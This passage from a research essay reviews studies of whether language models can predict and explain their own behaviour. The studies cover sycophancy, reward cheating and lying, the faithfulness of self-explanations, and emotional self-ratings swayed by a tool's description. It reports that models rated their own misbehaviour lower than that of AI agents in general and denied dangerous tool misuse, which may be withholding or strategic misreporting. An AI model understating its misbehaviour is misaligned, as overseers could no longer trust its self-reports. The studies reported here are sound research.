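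The drop in confidence could also occur because the alteration disrupts the network and lowers confidence in any answer, without giving the model information about the disruption. A simple check would be to ask the model how confident it is that Paris is in France. If the alteration lowered that confidence equally, the original drop would have little to do with knowledge of the change.

### Self-descriptions that fit other models equally well

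The same question arises when a model describes its general tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine sets of tests, including tests of discrimination, cheating for rewards and lying under pressure. One set measured how often a model gives in when a user disagrees with its correct answer to an exam question. Each model predicted this rate for different exam subjects. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for all of them, although its real rates varied.

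Across the nine sets, the predictions that models made from a description of the situation had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them their own past results raised this to 0.19, and showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. The correlation was no lower, at 0.28, when the researchers showed the same questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, rather than what the model itself would do.

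Blandfort and Pawar checked many possible reasons for the weak results. The main ones were as follows.

| Possible reason | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The measurements of behaviour are too noisy | Estimate the best correlation a perfect predictor could achieve | Models shown the exact questions typically reached 27% of it |
| Models hardly differ from one another | Estimate how much of the reliable variation is specific to a model | From about 4% in exam accuracy to about 97% in some agent tasks |
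| Models answer erratically | Compare two halves of their repeated predictions | Reliability of 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Models imagine different situations from those in the tests | Write new test cases from the same description | Predictions mostly fitted these no better, except on discrimination |
| Models don't know how the researchers measured the behaviour | Explain the measurement without showing the questions | No improvement |
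| The wording is unsuitable | Use formal, informal or slang versions | Helped on one set of tests, for one model |
| Models are reluctant to admit bad behaviour | Use formats that make an admission deniable | No general improvement |
| The models are too small | Test three leading models, with and without reasoning | No detectable improvement |

These checks rule out some reasons better than others. The interval for the difference between leading and smaller models ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest advantage is still possible. Blandfort and Pawar also accept that they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. A model that reliably gave the same false answer in every format would look much like one that didn't know the truth.

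The comparison between models is stronger evidence that they don't know their own tendencies. The researchers compared each model's predictions about itself, made while seeing the exact questions, with the behaviour of every model. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of others. If models knew their tendencies but understated them by a similar amount everywhere, their predictions should still have ranked situations in an order closer to their own behaviour than to another model's.

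The average of the other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with the tested model's behaviour, compared with 0.24 for the tested model's own predictions. Part of this gap arises because averaging cancels out some of the errors in individual predictions. After controlling for how other models behaved, the predictions a model made when it could see the questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with its own behaviour. Some of this may be self-knowledge, but it may also reflect a better reading of the questions.

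Asking a model about itself did change the level of its answers. On the six sets of tests where a high rate is harmful, models rated themselves an average of 15 percentage points lower than AI agents in general. On a set of tests of dangerous tool use, they denied that they would ever misbehave, but gave graded answers about AI agents in general. This looks like withholding, but the models also lack access to what drove their decisions. The information they gave only when asked about AI agents in general was mostly general knowledge of how AI systems behave.

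### What reports about states and traits imply for decisions

None of these predictions explains a particular decision. A model could correctly explain why it gave in to one user without being able to predict how often it gives in. Blandfort and Pawar found evidence that these abilities are separate. They trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its response to a single prompt, such as the second word. Its accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. A model's failure to describe its general traits accurately is therefore weak evidence that its explanations of individual decisions are unfaithful.

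But explanations of individual decisions can also be generic. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, other models' explanations were nearly as useful as a model's own for predicting its new judgements. Blandfort and Pawar add a reason to distrust explanations that reflect well on the model.

Reports about momentary states are even further from explanations of decisions. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 a task that was impossible because the system rejected every submission. With every action, the models had to rate their "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One tool was described as resetting the model's processing state but did nothing. After using it, models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (5) to "cautiously optimistic" (3), although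 the task was still impossible.

A tool with a neutral description had much less effect, and the soothing description alone produced the full drop. Szeider concludes that such ratings are unreliable evidence of progress on the task. That is right, but it doesn't establish an explanation fault. The description was part of the model's input and may have changed the hidden states that produced the ratings. Szeider allows for this possibility. The ratings would then be faithful reports of a state that words can easily manipulate.

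The experiments on altered hidden states have a different limitation, which is that they test whether a model can detect an experimenter's interference, an ability models normally have no reason to learn. An ordinary explanation only requires access to the information that produced the answer, such as the name Bergman. A model might therefore fail every one of Ferrara's tests and still explain the *Persona* answer faithfully. Ferrara accepts that the results bear only indirectly on ordinary computation.

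The work on invented characters comes closer, because its reports concern the weights behind a kind of choice. It shows that a large enough model can give accurate, model-specific reports, at least for five numerical preferences acquired in training, but those reports still describe a general policy.

A closer test of access would train two copies of a model to make the same choice for different reasons, as Zaman and Srivastava did with planted facts. One copy might choose a washing machine for Gregor Samsa because it is quiet, and the other might choose the same machine because it is cheap. An outsider who saw only the prompt and the choice would have to give both copies the same explanation. If each copy named its own reason, its explanation would contain information that the outsider lacked. Researchers could then intervene on the planted preference to see whether the explanation drew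 on the preference itself or on a description learned alongside it.
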